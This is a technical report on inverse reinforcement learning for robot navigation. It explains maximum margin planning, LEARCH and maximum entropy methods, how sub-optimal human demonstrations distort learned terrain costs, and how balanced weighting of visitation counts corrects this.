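# Learning cost functions from imperfect human demonstrations: how sub-optimal examples bias inverse reinforcement learning, and what weighting can correct

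## How a cost function is learned from demonstrated paths

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person was trying to achieve from examples of their behaviour. It expresses that goal as a cost function, which assigns each situation a number so that better behaviour has a lower total, or as a reward function, which is the same rule with the sign reversed. Roboticists adopted it because people find it much easier to show a machine a good route than to write down what makes the route good. Most methods assume that the examples are close to the best possible behaviour, but people often take detours, swing wide of obstacles and change their minds halfway. The learned cost function can then wrongly favour these habits.

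Much of this work began with off-road driving. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) worked with Crusher, a driverless vehicle built to cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Engineers usually tuned the cost function for such a vehicle by hand, which Silver and colleagues count among the "black arts" of mobile robotics. They had to settle a few thousand trade-offs, such as how far the vehicle should push through thick brush to avoid a small ditch. Each patch of ground came with dozens of measurements, most of which had no obvious relation to the right cost.

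### A map of road and grass

Suppose a robot has to cross a map that contains only road and grass. Its software divides the map into square cells, and each cell is a state, written x. Sensors or a satellite image supply a feature vector F for every state, which is a list of measurements. On a real vehicle the list would include measurements such as slope, vegetation density and colour. Here it has two entries, and is (1, 0) for road and (0, 1) for grass. The cost function C turns a feature vector into a positive number, and the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its cells. A planner is a search program, such as Dijkstra's algorithm or A-star, that returns the lowest-cost path from a start to a goal, called the planned path. A demonstration is a path that a person drove, or drew on the map, between the same two points.

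The learned cost depends on features of the terrain, such as grass, rather than on specific places. Learning it is worthwhile because a cost for grass learned in one field can guide the robot across another.

The inverse problem is to find costs under which the planner would have returned the demonstrated path. Suppose a person drives over 30 cells of road around a field instead of 20 cells of grass straight across it, and these are the only two routes. If each road cell has cost r and each grass cell has cost g, the demonstrated route has the lower total cost when 30r < 20g, or g > 1.5r. The demonstration therefore implies only that a grass cell costs more than 1.5 times as much as a road cell.

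### Why so many cost functions fit

The demonstrated path is optimal with a cost of 1 per cell for road and 1.6 for grass, but it is also optimal with grass at 100. These two cost functions would make a robot behave very differently on a new map. With grass at 1.6, it would cross ten cells of grass to avoid 17 cells of road, while with grass at 100 it would drive 900 cells of road to avoid the same ten cells of grass. The demonstration is also optimal if both costs are zero, because every path then has the same total cost. An algorithm that looked only for costs under which the demonstration is optimal could therefore return zeros and learn nothing from it.

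More data does not solve this problem. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, an observation that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, traces to Russell in 1998. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as an ill-posed problem.

Some of the remaining ambiguity in the cost function is harmless. Doubling every cost doesn't change which path has the lowest cost. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns each state x a number Φ(x) and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the cost of each move. Along a path, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(goal) − Φ(start), which is the same for every path between the two. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when demonstrators choose with some randomness but favour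 better options, behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential, however rich the data.

Adding a constant to every cell's cost can change which route the planner chooses. Suppose each road cell costs 1 and each grass cell costs 2, and the road route is 30 cells long while the grass route is 20. Adding 3 to every cell raises the road route's total from 30 to 120 and the grass route's from 40 to 100, so the planner switches to the grass because the constant adds more to the longer route. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that reward functions can agree with everything in the demonstrations and still disagree about the best action in unvisited states. If the learned costs are wrong for terrain that no demonstrator entered, nobody will notice until the robot gets there.

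Every method needs a rule for choosing among the cost functions that fit the demonstrations. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem, showed that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and suggested picking the one that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), aimed only to perform about as well as the expert, without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), looked for costs that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than the alternatives by a clear margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), assigned a probability to every path instead of selecting a single best one.

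### Maximum margin planning

A linear cost function has the form C(F) = w·F, where the weight vector w holds one number per feature. On the toy map, w is (r, g). The feature counts of a path P, written f(P), are the sum of the feature vectors of its cells, so the path costs w·f(P). The demonstration E has counts (30, 0), and the route over the grass has counts (0, 20).

The bare requirement is that w·f(E) ≤ w·f(P) for every path P with the same endpoints, and w = 0 meets it. Maximum margin planning closes the loophole by demanding a margin that grows with the difference between the paths. Each cell on the demonstration carries a loss of 0 and each cell off it a loss of 1. Let L(P) be the total loss along P. The requirement becomes

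w·f(E) ≤ w·f(P) − L(P), for every path P.

A path that nearly coincides with the demonstration needs to cost only slightly more than it, while a path that shares no cells with it must cost more by at least its own length. These margins use the loss values from Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search* (2009), which are 0 on the demonstration and 1 elsewhere. Silver and colleagues print the values the other way round, but they also write that very different paths need the larger margin, which only makes sense with the 2009 values.

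There are too many paths to check one by one, but if the requirement holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. The planner can find this path, called the loss-augmented planned path Q, by subtracting the loss from the cost of every cell and planning as usual. The subtraction applies only in training. It lowers the cost of every alternative, and learning continues until the demonstration has the lowest cost even after this reduction.

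Often no w satisfies the requirement for every demonstration at once, so the method charges for violations and does not forbid them. With a penalty on large weights added, the objective to minimise is

O(w) = λ‖w‖² + w·f(E) − min over P of [w·f(P) − L(P)].

The term after the penalty is the demonstration's cost minus the lowest loss-augmented cost among the candidate paths. This difference cannot be negative, because the demonstration is itself a candidate path and has zero loss. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, multiplying w by a large enough constant would turn even the smallest cost advantage into a full margin, making the margin meaningless.

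On the toy map, the all-zero answer now has a gap of 0 − (−20) = 20, so it is no longer a solution. The gap closes when 30r ≤ 20g − 20, or g ≥ 1.5r + 1. Among the pairs that close it, the penalty is lowest for the smallest. Planners such as A-star need positive costs, so the engineer sets a minimum cost, and the smallest pair has road at that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 and a weak penalty, road costs 0.1 and grass costs 1.15, a ratio of 11.5. The driver's choice shows only that the ratio exceeds 1.5, and the rest comes from the tie-breaking rule.

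The objective is convex, but it has kinks at the weights where the cheapest path changes, so ordinary gradient descent does not quite apply. A subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the surface from below, serves instead. While Q stays the same path the last term is linear in w, with slope f(Q), and so the subgradient is

2λw + f(E) − f(Q).

A step of size η against the gradient gives the update w ← w + η[f(Q) − f(E) − 2λw]. The algorithm then resets any cost that has dropped below the floor. With initial costs r = g = 1, η = 0.01 and no penalty, the planner picks the grass. The first update lowers the road cost to 1 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.7 and raises the grass cost to 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2, so the ratio of grass cost to road cost rises from 1 to 1.71.

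Throughout this report, we subtract demonstrated counts from planned counts and raise the cost wherever the result is positive. Papers that work with rewards, including the original *Maximum Margin Planning*, give the same quantities with the signs reversed.

Ratliff and colleagues trained their 2006 planner twice on the same satellite image, each time with a single example path. One path kept to the road and the other stayed under the trees. On a part of the map held back from training, the planner followed roads after learning from the first path and stayed in the woods after learning from the second, although nobody had labelled roads or trees. The method aims to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and does not assume that the demonstrator was minimising a cost.

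### LEARCH, step by step

A weighted sum of features is a restrictive form. Early methods relied on it, with features that engineers selected by hand, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes on the way to replacing them with a neural network. LEARCH, short for "learning to search", is an earlier way out. It keeps the maximum margin objective and lets the cost function take almost any shape, built up one small correction at a time. Silver and colleagues give the loop in this form:

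1. Compute the cost of every cell from its feature vector. In the first round every cost is 1.
2. For each demonstration, subtract the loss field from this cost map and plan from the same start to the same goal.
3. For each feature vector F, count how many cells with that vector the planned paths pass through, and how many the demonstrations pass through. Subtract to get U(F), planned minus demonstrated.
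4. Fit a regressor R, any standard program that predicts a number from a list of features. Its target at F is +1 where U(F) is positive and −1 where it is negative, and the weight on that target is the size of U(F). Feature vectors with U(F) = 0 drop out.
5. Multiply every cost by e^(ηR(F)) and return to the first step.

The third step uses visitation counts in place of the linear method's feature counts. Cells on the planned path are positive examples, whose costs should rise, and cells on the demonstrated path are negative examples, whose costs should fall. If both paths cross the same kind of ground equally often, their contributions cancel.

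U(F) shows which costs to change, but only at the exact feature vectors that some path visited. Changing the cost at those points alone would fit the training map but would not transfer to anything else. The regressor spreads each correction to similar terrain, and the choice of regressor determines what counts as similar. The exponential in the last step keeps costs positive without a floor, and because corrections multiply, costs can come to differ by orders of magnitude within a few rounds.

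Here is the first round on the toy map, with η = 0.1. All costs are 1, so the road route costs 30 and the grass route costs 20, or 0 after the loss comes off. The planner returns the grass route. U is 20 for grass and 0 − 30 = −30 for road. The targets are therefore +1 for grass with weight 20 and −1 for road with weight 30. A regressor that can treat the two terrains separately fits both targets exactly. Grass rises to e^0.1 = 1.105, road falls to e^−0.1 = 0.905, and their ratio is 1.22, still short of 1.5. Further rounds repeat the same correction:

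| Updates made | Road cell | Grass cell | Cost of demonstration | Cost of grass route | Grass route minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 1.105 | 27.1 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 1.221 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 1.350 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 0.497 | 2.014 | 14.9 | 40.3 | 20.3 |

After three updates, the demonstration has a lower cost than the other route. Because of the handicap, learning continues until the seventh update, when the demonstration's cost is lower even with 20 subtracted from the other route's cost. The planned path then matches the demonstration, every U(F) is zero, and the costs stop changing, at a ratio of about 4.1.

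The weights of 20 and 30 made no difference in this example because the regressor could fit both targets, but they matter when it has to compromise. If road and grass had identical features, R would have to return one number for both. Least squares would give the weighted average, (20 − 30)/50 = −0.2, and all costs would fall by about 2 per cent only because the demonstration was the longer path. An unachievable demonstration, one the planner would not reproduce under any allowed cost function, distorts the learned costs in this way. Balanced weighting addresses this by giving the positive and negative examples equal total weight.

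Counting is harder on a real robot than on a toy map. Many planners average costs over a window as wide as the vehicle, so each step along a path must add to the count of every cell in the window. The planner in the outdoor experiments of Ratliff and colleagues also crossed cells at an angle, so a single cell could add up to √2 to a count, depending on the distance travelled inside it.

LEARCH resembles an older, simpler method that trains a classifier by labeling the ground a person drove over as good and the ground nearby as bad, but it chooses its bad examples differently. A cell beside the demonstrated path may be good ground that the driver had no reason to use. LEARCH makes a cell a positive example, meaning one whose cost should rise, only if the planner's route went through it, which means the driver passed up a route that the current costs rate as lower in cost. The cost of ground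 under the demonstration falls only until the demonstrated path has the lowest total cost, so a stretch of it can keep a high cost if the way around is worse.

The exponential matters a good deal. In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues compared linear maximum margin planning with a version of LEARCH whose regressor was also linear, so the main difference was whether the features' contributions to the cost were added or multiplied. The only features were blurred copies of a grey-scale satellite image. The best linear costs were so nearly uniform that the planner just took the shortest path, while the exponentiated version reproduced the expert's behaviour on held-out terrain after six rounds. The researchers chose crude features to bring out the contrast, but the exponentiated version also did better on a similar navigation problem with colour, texture and multi-spectral features.

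### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues argued that maximum margin planning works poorly when no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which is usually the case with human drivers. They therefore stopped looking for a single best path.

Take all the probability distributions over paths whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrations. Many fit. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of them, the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. In a world where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

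p(P) = e^(−w·f(P)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−w·f(P)) over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to one. Cheap paths are likely and expensive ones exponentially less so. The weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. For a single demonstration,

log p(E) = −w·f(E) − log Z.

Differentiating the first term with respect to w gives −f(E). Differentiating −log Z gives the expected feature counts f̄, the average of f(P) over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore f̄ − f(E), and the uphill step is w ← w + η[f̄ − f(E)].

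Apart from the penalty, this update differs from the maximum margin update only in replacing f(Q), the feature counts of a single planned path, with f̄, a weighted average of the feature counts of many paths. Both methods learn from the difference between these counts and the demonstration's. Ziebart and colleagues write the gradient in terms of rewards, as demonstrated minus expected counts. The gradient can also be computed cell by cell, because f̄ is the sum over cells of the feature vector times the expected number of visits.

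On the toy map, with r = g = 1, the model gives the road route a probability of about 0.00005. The expected counts are 20 cells of grass and almost no road, so the update is −30 for road and +20 for grass, the same as before to within a hundredth. At r = 1 and g = 1.5, the routes have equal cost, so each has probability one half and the update shrinks to −15 and +10. The update never reaches zero, because the one demonstrated driver took the road and the best fit would give that route probability 1, which is impossible with finite costs.

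The model is most useful when drivers choose different routes. If nine in ten take the road, the predicted and observed counts match when 20g − 30r = ln 9, or about 2.2. The tenth driver's choice replaces the inequality with an equation, but the equation has more than one solution. For example, r = 1 gives g = 1.61, and r = 2 gives g = 3.11. The scale of the costs now matters too. Doubling both would leave a planner's choice unchanged, but here it would raise the predicted share of road drivers from 90 to nearly 99 per cent.

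A real map has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts in two passes. The first pass works back from the goal and computes, for each cell, the sum of e^(−cost) over all the ways to finish from there. Each move's share of that sum is its probability. The second pass works forward from the start, splits the probability at each cell among the possible moves according to those shares, and adds up how much passes through each cell.

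Paths may loop, so the sum that defines Z has infinitely many terms and can diverge even when all costs are positive. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, lists among the conditions for a finite sum that loops must not be too attractive. On a large grid with four moves from each cell, the number of possible walks grows about fourfold with every extra step, so a uniform cost must exceed roughly ln 4, or 1.39, per cell for the sum to be finite.

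Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces over twelve weeks covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. To exclude loops and save time, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their endpoints. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for a rule that picked the fastest roads. The lead is modest, and the test measures only how well the model predicts routes. It cannot show whether the model learned the drivers' true costs, because those are unknown.

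Gleave and Toyer explain that the model treats a driver's departures from the best action as random mistakes. Random mistakes scatter around the low-cost routes and partly cancel over many trips, but a habit of driving further than necessary shifts the counts in the same direction every time. If a person drives over ten more cells of road than the trip requires, the demonstrated road count rises from 30 to 40, and neither update has a term that separates the ten extra cells from the thirty necessary ones.

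## Recognising how imperfect demonstrations distort the learned costs

The harm the extra cells do depends on why the demonstrated path includes them. LEARCH and the maximum entropy model both learn from the difference between two sets of counts, so a flaw in a demonstration distorts the costs by changing how many cells of each terrain lie on the demonstrated path. Over many demonstrations, these changes largely cancel if the flaw shifts the counts in a different direction each time, but not if it adds to the same count every time.

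### What each imperfection does to the counts

People often take a slightly longer route than they need to through fairly uniform terrain. In an example from Silver and colleagues, a driver turns left around a large obstacle when turning right would have been a little shorter. Drivers may also make wider turns than necessary. Both habits add cells of ordinary ground to the demonstrated count, which lowers the learned cost of ordinary ground.

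Small steering errors move a path a cell or two to the side. On open ground the neighbouring cells have almost the same features, so the feature counts barely change. Beside a ditch the counts do change, because the errors move the path sometimes towards the ditch and sometimes away from it. Even when steering errors have no preferred direction, they never cancel completely, because a wobbly line between two points is longer than a straight one.

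Passing too close to an obstacle lowers its learned cost when the planner averages costs over a window as wide as the vehicle. A path that skims a line of trees adds tree cells to the demonstrated total. On one of Silver and colleagues' training maps, two example paths ran slightly too close to the trees, and the cost of trees stayed too low for the planner to reproduce one of them. Keeping too far away does less harm if the driver does it consistently, since a high cost for ground near obstacles explains it. If the driver leaves two metres at one boulder and six at the next, no single cost explains both, and the excess clearance appears as extra path length.

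Drivers also know things that the robot does not. A driver who remembers that a smooth track ends at a locked gate will take the rough ground beside it. The sensors record only that the driver avoided the smooth track, so the update raises the cost of smooth track and lowers the cost of rough ground. Timing causes another problem when the algorithm learns from a moving vehicle's sensors. Nobody records what path the driver intended at each moment, so the algorithm uses the rest of the drive as a substitute. Silver and colleagues describe a driver who probably meant to go straight on until a dead end came into view. In the training example from just before then, the path already bends away, although the sensors had not yet detected any reason for it to do so.

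Two sensible drivers can give contradictory demonstrations. On the map from the previous section, suppose one driver takes the 30 cells of road and another takes the 20 cells of grass. With all costs at 1 and the training handicap in place, the planner returns the route that each driver did not take. The road driver's example contributes −30 for road and +20 for grass, and the grass driver's contributes +30 for road and −20 for grass. Both totals are zero, so LEARCH stops in its first round with its starting costs unchanged. One person who applies different standards on different days has the same effect.

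Some demonstrations are mistakes. An accidental drive through a ditch lowers the learned cost of ditches, and because careful drivers rarely go near one, few other examples raise it again. Asking experts to clean up the data afterwards doesn't help much. Silver and colleagues point out that a person may be no better at spotting small errors than at avoiding them, and that removing every imperfect demonstration would discard a large part of the training data.

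### The unachievable demonstration

LEARCH assumes that at least one allowed cost function would make the planner return the demonstrated path. Demonstrations that break this assumption are unachievable, and many of them are easy to recognise. If another route between the same endpoints uses no more cells of any terrain than the demonstration, and fewer of at least one, that route has a lower cost under every positive cost function.

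Less obvious cases involve two alternatives. Suppose a demonstration crosses 10 cells of road and 10 of grass, while one alternative crosses 16 of road and 3 of grass and another crosses 3 of road and 16 of grass. Neither alternative crosses fewer cells of both terrains, but together they cost 19(r + g), where r and g are the costs per cell of road and grass. Driving the demonstration twice costs 20(r + g), so at least one alternative is cheaper than the demonstration for any positive r and g.

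For example, a person might cross a field of uniform grass by a route of 24 cells when the only other route takes 20. Every cell has the same feature vector, so there is only one count, U = 20 − 24 = −4. The regressor receives a single target of −1, and with η = 0.1 the cost of grass falls by about 10 per cent. In the next round the planner still returns the shorter route, so U is still −4 and the cost falls by another 10 per cent.

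| Updates made | Grass cell | Cost of demonstration | Cost of planned path | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

Silver and colleagues show that whenever all cells share one feature vector, the gradient depends only on the lengths of the two paths. Lowering the cost of grass therefore does not shrink the next step. The 24-cell path would be as good as the 20-cell one only if grass cost exactly zero, and repeated multiplication never reaches zero. The linear method from the previous section instead subtracts a fixed amount. With η = 0.01, it lowers the cost of grass by 0.04 at each update until the cost reaches a floor of 0.1 on the 23rd update, where it stays.

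Underestimating the cost of grass changes the robot's route only when the map includes other terrain, because on grass alone the planner takes the straight line at any positive cost. Suppose road should cost 1 and grass 3, so that the robot would accept up to three cells of road to avoid one of grass. If detours across fields have lowered grass to 1.2, the robot will leave the road at almost every bend. The regressor also lowers the cost of terrain that resembles grass, such as low scrub. Because detours mostly cross ordinary, passable ground, the terrains that a robot most often has to choose between end up with similarly low costs, which Silver and colleagues describe as a loss of dynamic range.

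Enough detours can also outweigh a good demonstration. The driver who chose 30 cells of road over 20 of grass contributes −30 for road and +20 for grass, and from that example alone LEARCH learned to prefer the road in three updates. Six more demonstrations from open fields, each four cells too long, contribute −24 for grass and bring its total down to −4. Both terrains then have a target of −1, so their costs fall by about 10 per cent a round and stay equal, and the planner keeps crossing the grass however long training lasts. A single demonstration with a detour of more than 20 cells would have the same effect.

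Silver and colleagues show a case with only three example paths. One path crossed a stretch of grass less directly than it could have, and was therefore unachievable. It lowered the learned cost of grass so much that the planner failed to reproduce one of the other two. Rebalancing the counts, which the next section explains, fixed this.

### The same detour under maximum entropy

The maximum entropy model leaves room for sub-optimal paths, as *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out, because it makes costly paths unlikely but not impossible. On the field of grass, with a cost of c per cell, the two routes cost 20c and 24c. The probability of the long one is therefore

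e^(−24c) / (e^(−20c) + e^(−24c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(4c)).

Fitting the model means choosing c so that this probability equals q, the share of trips that took the long route. This gives c = ln((1 − q)/q) / 4. When people take the long route 10 per cent of the time, the fitted cost is about 0.55 per cell. At 30 per cent it is 0.21, and at 50 per cent it is zero. At 60 per cent it is −0.10, so the model now treats driving on grass as desirable.

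At 10 per cent, occasional lapses lower the fitted cost, but the model still correctly ranks the short route as better. Random choice alone cannot push the cost below zero, because a person who chose by tossing a coin would take each route half the time, which gives a fitted cost of zero. A negative value requires something that favours the long route, such as a habit of always turning left.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) separates these two influences. Each demonstrator has an inverse temperature β, which measures how reliably that person picks the better option, and an error ε in how the person perceives the reward. In terms of costs, the probability of the long route is 1 / (1 + e^(4β(c + ε))), and the ordinary fit returns β(c + ε) instead of c. A low β shrinks the estimate towards zero. An ε opposite in sign to c can flip the estimate's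 sign, and collecting more trips from the same person makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

With a single demonstration, q is 1 and no finite cost fits. The gradient is always negative, so c falls without limit unless a penalty on large weights stops it. LEARCH drives the same cost towards zero, and only its exponential update keeps it positive. Ratliff and colleagues object on related grounds to methods that require an optimal policy to match the demonstrated counts. Such a policy almost never exists on real problems, since experts are rarely optimal and don't move through the simplified world in which the robot plans.

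The negative numbers depend on there being only two routes. On an open grid with four moves from each cell, a goal 20 cells straight ahead can be reached in 20 moves in only one way, but in 24 moves in more than 70,000 ways. The model therefore predicts much wandering even when the cost per move is high, and fitting it to people who averaged 24 moves would give a cost of about 2.5 per move. The error is still in the same direction, because a shorter average would give a higher cost.

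### What controlled studies found

Nobody knows a real driver's true costs, so researchers who want to measure the distortion use simulated demonstrators. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) ran maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a five-by-five grid, with 200 trajectories per run and 100 runs per setting. The main test was whether an agent that followed the recovered reward still reached the goal.

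When the demonstrators took a random action at some steps, the agent reached the goal in every run until the chance of a random action was 70 per cent per step. At that level it failed in two runs out of 100, and at 80 per cent it failed in 17. Perdikis also tried mixing good trajectories with ones in which the demonstrator took a wrong action about half the time. The agent reached the goal in every run, even when 80 per cent of the trajectories were bad.

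The results were much worse when Perdikis distorted the demonstrators' policy, so that all 200 trajectories had the same odd tendencies in the same cells. Failures appeared when only 5 per cent of the state-action pairs were affected, and became more common from 15 per cent on. Yet the recovered rewards were closer to the reward recovered from clean demonstrations, differing from it by at most about 35 per cent, against 120 per cent under heavy random noise. Small errors that all demonstrators share can therefore do more harm than large ones that vary between trajectories, and the average error in the reward is a poor guide to how the robot will behave. The distortions in this study were arbitrary, however, and a human habit such as cutting corners might be easier or harder to cope with.

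Random noise also shrinks the recovered reward in a larger problem. In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Wang and Klabjan (2018) had two predators chase two prey on a grid, with each player deviating from good play 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the time. Their algorithm does not assume that the players are optimal. The correlation between the recovered reward and the true one was about 0.65 at all three noise levels, but the range of the recovered reward narrowed as the noise increased. Since rescaling a reward doesn't change which action is best, the resulting strategies were about equally good. Two algorithms that assume optimal demonstrations never exceeded a correlation of 0.28 on the same data.

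The regulariser, a term added to the objective, helped Wang and Klabjan. It kept the variance of the reward near a set value to prevent the scale from collapsing to zero, and favoured rewards that fell as the average distance between predators and prey grew. An engineer without such prior knowledge should expect worse results.

The difference between random and one-sided errors also appears in behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly instead of learning a cost. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) tests behaviour cloning on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object. With Gaussian noise centred on zero, the robot succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Shifting the noise by a constant 0.4 reduced this to 9 per cent. With uniform noise, the same shift reduced success from 75 per cent to zero.

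In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) varied the type of error more systematically by altering, one piece at a time, the calculation an ideal planner uses to value its options. Some of their simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, while others overrated their luck or their control over events. The researchers then measured how much probability an exact statistical inference gave to the true reward. Inference that treated a systematic bias as random noise could do worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

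In one of their examples, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. Under the noise model, this walk is likely only if the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, so the inference overrates the small reward. Assuming the right kind of bias helped a great deal in many cases, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

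Chan and colleagues also found that imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four rewards they had, so watching them removed almost none of the uncertainty about the reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, and watching them removed half of the uncertainty. Only an observer who already knows the bias has this advantage, and inferring the bias from behaviour is a hard problem, discussed in a later section.

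Another bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023), examined impatience. On a grid with a small, a medium and a big reward, a patient agent ended at the big reward in 46 per cent of its trips. An agent that discounted future rewards by 10 per cent per step ended there in only 9 per cent, and at the medium reward in 73 per cent. Zatezalo fitted the maximum entropy model to agents with a range of discount rates. The recovered reward function led to the big reward only when the demonstrator discounted by less than 5 per cent per step. For all the other demonstrators, the model treated impatience as a lack of interest in the big reward.

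### When the algorithm does the discounting

Discounting can also cause errors when it is part of the learning algorithm, even if the demonstrations are perfect. Many methods weight a visit at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, before comparing the demonstrator's visits with the learner's. With γ = 0.99, the visits after step 300 together get only 5 per cent of the total weight.

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, argue that giving more weight to early states favours policies that imitate the expert's opening moves. A policy with a long mixing time, which takes many steps to settle into its long-run pattern of state visits, can score badly because of how it began, even if that pattern exactly matches the expert's, while a policy that copies the opening and then strays loses little. They propose a comparison that gives more weight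 to later states and report better performance on several standard simulated control tasks, although better scores alone don't prove that correcting the bias caused the improvement.

The same weighting makes a demonstrator's later errors count less. A detour 300 steps into a recording has a twentieth of the effect of an identical detour at the start. LEARCH treats the two alike because it adds up visits along the whole path to the goal without discounting.

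### Signs to look for during training

Ratliff and colleagues measure sub-optimality by the gap between the cost of the demonstration and the cost of the lowest-cost path. A persistent gap is the clearest sign of an unachievable demonstration, but the gap can shrink even when the demonstration is unachievable. In the table above, it falls from 4 to 0.07 in 40 updates, although the planner never comes any closer to the demonstrated route. Silver and colleagues therefore divide the demonstration's cost by the planned path's cost. This ratio stays at 1.2 throughout for the field of grass, whereas for the achievable road demonstration in the previous section it falls from 1.5 to 1.23 after one update, 1.01 after two and 1 after three.

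It also helps to plot the costs themselves on a logarithmic scale. When the demonstrations are achievable and consistent, the updates die out and the lines level off. An unachievable demonstration can produce a line that keeps falling at a steady slope. In a maximum entropy model, the equivalent symptom is a weight that drifts to zero or changes sign for terrain that nobody has reason to seek out. If all costs fall together, the planner's choices stay the same and the cause may be just random noise. A fall in the cost of one common terrain relative to the others is more serious.

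When training ends, the learned cost function may still fail to reproduce some demonstrations. The person may have chosen badly, the cost function may be too simple to express a good choice, or the sensors may have missed whatever the person was reacting to. To help narrow down the cause, Silver and colleagues fit an especially flexible cost function to one demonstration at a time and look for moments at which the remaining gap is a statistical outlier. If they find one, the original cost function's simplicity is probably not the cause. The test cannot distinguish a driver's mistake from a missing measurement, so an engineer still has to look at the place on the map.

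A bad cost map can still have a good ratio. If training has flattened all the costs to nearly the same value, the ratio is just the length of the demonstration divided by the length of the shortest path. For a person whose routes are 5 per cent too long, that is 1.05, which looks excellent. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports misleading ratios in a comparison of off-road cost maps on 356 human drives. One map produced paths close to the right length, with a length ratio of 0.92, by cutting through terrain the drivers had avoided. A map based on height alone had competitive ratios but matched the drivers' actual paths worst.

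The researchers therefore ranked the maps by Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. It is measured in metres on the ground, so lowering the costs cannot improve it. They also found that learning from paths alone left the costs almost uniform outside the corridor where people had driven, so a planner there has to rely mostly on distance.

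## Normalising visitation counts to balance positive and negative examples

On the field of uniform grass, the demonstration supplies 24 negative examples and the planned path supplies 20 positive ones. All 44 are grass, so the cost of grass falls only because the negative examples outnumber the positive ones. Imbalanced training data has the same effect on a classifier. If it cannot distinguish two classes, it makes the fewest errors by assigning everything to the larger one. The standard remedy is to give both classes the same total weight, and balanced weighting does this for the cells of planned and demonstrated paths.

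Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, proposed the correction for costs learned from satellite and aerial data. Silver and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2010, with an equation, an algorithm and a theorem. The equation does what they intended, but the algorithm computes something different, and the theorem is false as stated.

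### The balanced update

Let U₊(F) be the number of cells with feature vector F on the planned paths, and U₋(F) the number on the demonstrations. N₊ and N₋ are the total numbers of cells on each side. The plain LEARCH update works from the difference U₊(F) − U₋(F). The balanced update divides each count by its own total before subtracting:

B(F) = U₊(F)/N₊ − U₋(F)/N₋.

B(F) is the share of planned cells that have the features F minus the share of demonstrated cells that have them. On the field of grass both shares are 100 per cent, so B = 20/20 − 24/24 = 0 and the cost of grass does not change. If the planner already reproduces every demonstration, the two sets of counts are identical, so B is again zero and balancing does not change the cost function.

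Each set of shares adds up to one, so the values of B always add up to zero. The balanced update therefore never pushes all costs down together, whereas the plain update does so in response to a detour.

When the two paths cross entirely different terrain, balancing changes little. For the driver who takes 30 cells of road to avoid 20 of grass, the plain differences are +20 for grass and −30 for road, and the balanced ones are +1 and −1, so the cost of grass still rises and the cost of road still falls.

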